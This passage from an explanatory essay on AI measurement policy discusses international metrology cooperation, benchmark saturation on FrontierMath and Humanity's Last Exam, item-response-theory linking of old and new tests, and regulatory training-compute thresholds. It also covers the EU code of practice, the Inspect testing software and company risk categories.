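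Experts can also use experiments to settle questions that a congress can't, as scientists did for the ohm and the volt when they met in Washington in 1910.

The case for state negotiation is that scientists have no authority to decide, for example, whether a company may sell a model with a given score. A laboratory also cannot force a company to hand over a closed model for testing. Governments can do both, and they decide how much risk their citizens will bear. The BIPM's scientists also needed diplomats to create and fund their bureau.

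The institutes aren't fully independent of their governments either. NIST sends scientists to international metrology committees and houses the centre that promised to advocate for American interests. China's NIM answers to SAMR, which issued the national guideline on AI metrology. Scientists from the two could still agree on how to calculate an uncertainty, but their governments could stop them from sharing models or data.

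Legal metrology offers a way to combine international rule-drafting with national lawmaking. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), a treaty body, drafts model rules for instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps, and governments then decide whether to put them into law. *Examples of international activities* (2026), a page from OIML's AI subgroup, lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative alongside the principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. According to the same page, the BIPM task group is preparing an overview of AI regulation from a metrological point of view.

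The task group's terms of reference do not extend to setting limits on AI systems, so it could work on measurement without waiting for governments to agree on thresholds. NIST and NIM could begin with a small comparison. Each would run the same open-weight model on the same public tasks and send its score and uncertainty to a third institute before seeing the other's. Both governments would have to allow the comparison, but neither institute would have to reveal a secret test or accept the other's judgement about safety.

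## Which AI tests and thresholds are becoming hard to replace

Most AI tests so far have stopped being useful too quickly for anyone to get locked into them. The laws, software and labels around the tests last longer, and some are spreading mainly because other people already use them.

### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level maths problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for the model, which was released in September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, the best score was 8% in early 2025. By November 2026 it was 74.2%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for the new model.

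Shops can keep using the yard indefinitely because it still measures cloth, but a saturated test no longer separates a good model from a better one, so testers have to replace it regardless of what others do. This protects them from lock-in, but it also makes a benchmark score a poor basis for a law. A government rule adopted in July 2025 to regulate any model that solved half of Tier 4 would have covered no model that summer. By September 2026, it would have covered all five models whose scores OpenAI listed, the lowest of which was 73.2%.

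The drawback is that testers can no longer compare models over time. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. A far better model could solve only one more.

Even the scores in the climb from 5% to 97.6% don't all come from the same version of the test. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025 because they kept running out. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. It released the corrected version in June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4, which leaves 31 of the original 50 unchanged. If the old version had marked right answers wrong on every faulty problem, a perfect model would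 have scored about 62% on it.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the revision raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, so the progress is real even though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the progress. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 it couldn't have seen, a difference that could be due to chance.

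The Humanity's Last Exam figures have a similar problem, because the 8% came from models without tools and the 74.2% from a model with them. A summary of an earlier Anthropic test report, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives one model's score as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code.

AI models have more room to improve on real work than on exam questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Such a test should stay useful longer, but it relies on the judgement of one organization's staff, which is harder for others to copy than a list of questions.

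### Linking an old test to a new one

Testers can recover some of the lost comparison if at least one model takes both tests. The usual method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that success depends only on the gap between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty *b*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and the unit of both θ and *b* is the logit. Suppose a model scores 60% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its ability is the same both times and cancels, much as the rabbits' sensitivity did in the insulin test, so the difference in difficulty is

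$$b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 0.405 + 0.847 \approx 1.25$$

A later model that was run only on the new test scores 70%, or 0.847 logits. On the old test it would have scored 0.847 + 1.25 ≈ 2.10 logits, or about 89%.

The estimate is rough. If each test has 100 questions, chance alone could put the later model's score on the old test anywhere from about 80% to 94%. Errors also accumulate, so four replacements in a row, each linked through one model, would leave a 95% range of about ±1.2 logits, nearly as wide as the step between the two tests. Testers can narrow this range with longer tests and more models. They also have to link the tests before the old one saturates, because a score near 100% gives little information about how far above the test a model is.

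OpenAI's announcement shows the problem with waiting to replace a test until models reach its maximum score. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%. If both versions score success in the same way, Sol's results imply that the new version is about 4.1 logits (log-odds units) harder. Astra's score on the new version then predicts about 98% on the old one, close to its actual 100%, but almost any strong model would have passed this check. If Sol had seen some of the old flaws in training, part of the 4.1 logits would reflect that exposure rather than a difference in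 difficulty.

### What the method takes for granted

The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same single ability, that the questions within each test are about equally hard, and that every question separates weak models from strong ones equally well. It also assumes that the models' answers are independent and that the tester's setup stays the same.

The second and third assumptions imply that scores on the two tests, in logits, lie on a line with a slope of 1. Costa checked this on six models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976, with a 95% range of 0.79 to 1.16. Across that range, the 89% in the example would become anything from 87% to 93%, which is tolerable. However, a check on six models can reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more, and MMLU-Pro also changed the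 kind of reasoning involved.

A coding agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools, prompts and retries. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. GPT-4o solved 26% of the tasks in one company's scaffold and 38% to 39% in two others, a gap of almost 0.6 logits, or nearly half the difference between the two tests in the example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did best in the first scaffold, so testers can't correct for each scaffold by a fixed amount.

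*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) made the broadest criticism. School exams have thousands of test takers and perhaps fifty questions, but AI benchmarks usually have few models and thousands of questions, and the models' abilities may be clustered instead of spread along a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

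Bulut reports a warning that estimates of question difficulty are poor with only 30 test takers, and followed the same source's advice to test the method on simulated data first. With 166 runs, the results were reassuring, at least for rankings. A more flexible model, which lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones, fitted better, but its ability estimates correlated 0.995 with those from the Rasch model.

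That flexible model has a drawback for regulators. *Position* (2025) points out that the model can give two AI systems with equal accuracy different ability estimates because they failed on different questions. The Rasch model gives them the same estimate if both take the same questions, and a company would find that easier to accept.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that answers to some questions are more correlated than ability alone explains. A hundred such questions carry less information than a hundred independent ones, so the 80% to 94% range above is probably too narrow.

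*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that the method recovers the true order of systems better than plain averaging does when the systems have attempted different questions. But the paper acknowledges that its tests outside language tasks favour the method, because they used invented data that already followed an item response model. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues offer a practical way to extend a scale. They estimate the difficulty of an old set of questions once, hold those values fixed, and fit each new test to them. This resembles testing a new insulin standard against the old one.

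Keeping old tests in use may require running only a small share of their questions. In Bulut's replay of past results, 25 well-chosen tasks out of 500 recovered a run's ability with a correlation of 0.98. The post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, reports predicting performance from 1% to 3% of the questions.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding the chain of links by using people as the reference, because a population of AI models changes too fast. On its scale, with a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. A weakness is that a language model has to estimate how the world's population would do, using results from the few groups that took each test. The scale would also give little guidance on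 problems that almost nobody can solve, such as those in Tier 4.

### What lasts longer

The questions change every year or two, but much of what surrounds them stays in place.

| What people have fixed | Who would pay for a change | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Newly covered companies if it falls, the public if it rises too far | The European Commission can amend it, unless Parliament or the member states object |
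| California and New York thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> | The same groups | The state legislature passes a new law |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office can arrange a review, and a formal standard can take its place |
| European harmonised standards | Companies that have certified products against them | Standards bodies revise them and the Commission accepts the new version |
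| Inspect, the British institute's testing software | Everyone who has written tests in it | Its maintainers update it, and anyone may copy and alter the code |
| Company risk categories | Outsiders who track them over time | The company rewrites them |

#### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, partly because it has a natural unit. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so their trends change with the scale someone picks.

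President Biden introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number that September in its law on frontier AI, and New York followed in December. Changing the number would cost companies little, since they wouldn't have to rebuild anything. But legislators can cite precedents for 10<sup>26</sup> and would have to justify a different number. This lock-in is weaker than the one that kept Britain's shops on imperial units, and a determined legislature could end it in one session.

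A fixed threshold changes its effect as AI develops. Costa cites an estimate that training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today would by then also cover models trained with a tenth as much compute as the largest. Developers also keep getting more ability from the same compute, so dangerous models may begin to fall below the threshold. The EU's rule partly allows for these changes, because its threshold creates only a presumption, which a company can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

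Outsiders will struggle to judge when a training-compute threshold needs changing. In Costa's sample, 19 of 27 closed models had no public estimate of training compute, including every closed model released in 2026, while all 35 open-weight models had one. Regulators can demand the figure from companies, but researchers trying to show that a threshold no longer fits would lack data for the models that matter most.

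#### The code of practice and the late standards

The EU's AI law lets companies rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code is provisional, as the electrical units were before 1948, but signatories have organized their risk reports around it, so whoever drafts the eventual standard will be under pressure to copy its structure.

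Standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, are well behind schedule. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025, and the rules they support were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In spring 2026 Parliament and the member states instead backed those deadlines as fixed start dates. That was probably wise, because a start that depends on a committee finishing gives anyone who dislikes the rules a reason to slow the committee down, and Australia's experience with metric units suggests that firms prepare for a date they believe will hold.

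Delays to the European standards for the EU's AI Act also risk locking companies into other standards. Some are already certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that doesn't by itself satisfy the Act, and more companies will pay for such alternatives the longer the European standards take.

#### Testing software

Inspect, a free program for running AI tests that the British institute released in 2024, is probably the strongest example of a testing tool with a growing base of users. METR switched to Inspect from its own software when it revised its task-length test in January 2026. Epoch AI runs the FrontierMath benchmark on Inspect and raised the benchmark's version number when it upgraded Inspect in December 2025 and again in January 2026, although the questions hadn't changed.

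Epoch was right to do so, because software is part of the measurement. In the first joint government test, differences between the institutes' programs changed Llama's maths score by several points. If everyone used Inspect, most such disagreements would disappear, but laboratories could no longer catch a fault in Inspect by comparing their results.

A group that stopped using Inspect would have to rewrite its tests and rerun old models to keep its scores comparable. One government's institute maintains the program, which makes it a little like the Greenwich meridian, except that any country can copy it and develop its own version.

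A shared file format would make evaluations easier to replace. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common schema and a public repository for evaluation results, so that scores stay readable after the software that produced them is gone. Recording the answers doesn't settle every dispute, though. In one of the paper's case studies, the evidence wasn't enough to separate differences in the models from differences in the software that served them.

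#### Company risk categories

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The company then released a version that refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working attack for a known flaw. Google DeepMind also uses the word "critical", but its "critical capability levels" are the thresholds themselves, not the top grade of a scale, and nobody can convert one company's categories into the other's.

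These categories are easy to change, and OpenAI cut its four levels to two in April 2025. California's law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the revised text and the reasons for it. The law lets each company decide what its framework says but makes the documents permanent. Insurers, customers and governments may come to rely on particular labels, which a company would then find awkward to redefine. A common scale would be easiest to introduce before that happens.

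### Fixing early or waiting

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for using compute thresholds now. Regulators can apply one before anyone has tested a model, and use it as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds will probably fail. Heim and Koessler didn't want compute alone to decide what a company must do, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They mainly disagree about whether governments will keep the thresholds up to date. Thresholds are fairly easy to update in the EU and harder to update in the American states.

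In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause its AI rules for two years, partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. The companies stood to gain from postponing costs, but they were right that nobody can comply efficiently with a requirement whose details don't exist. However, a delay leaves people without the rules' protection in the meantime, and those people are harder to organize than company executives.

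Evaluators should agree on what records to keep before they set thresholds. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish the result for each question, not just the total. Someone can write a program later to convert a clumsy format, but if evaluators keep no such records and a company withdraws a closed model, nobody can link that model's scores to a new test.

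Setting a threshold early is risky because a wrong number can exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. A legislature can limit the damage by making the threshold expire unless legislators vote to renew it. Under most current laws, an outdated threshold stays in force if legislators do nothing, as leap seconds did for twenty years while delegates at the International Telecommunication Union postponed a decision. An expiry date would force legislators to review the evidence again, but it would also give opponents regular chances to let the rule lapse.
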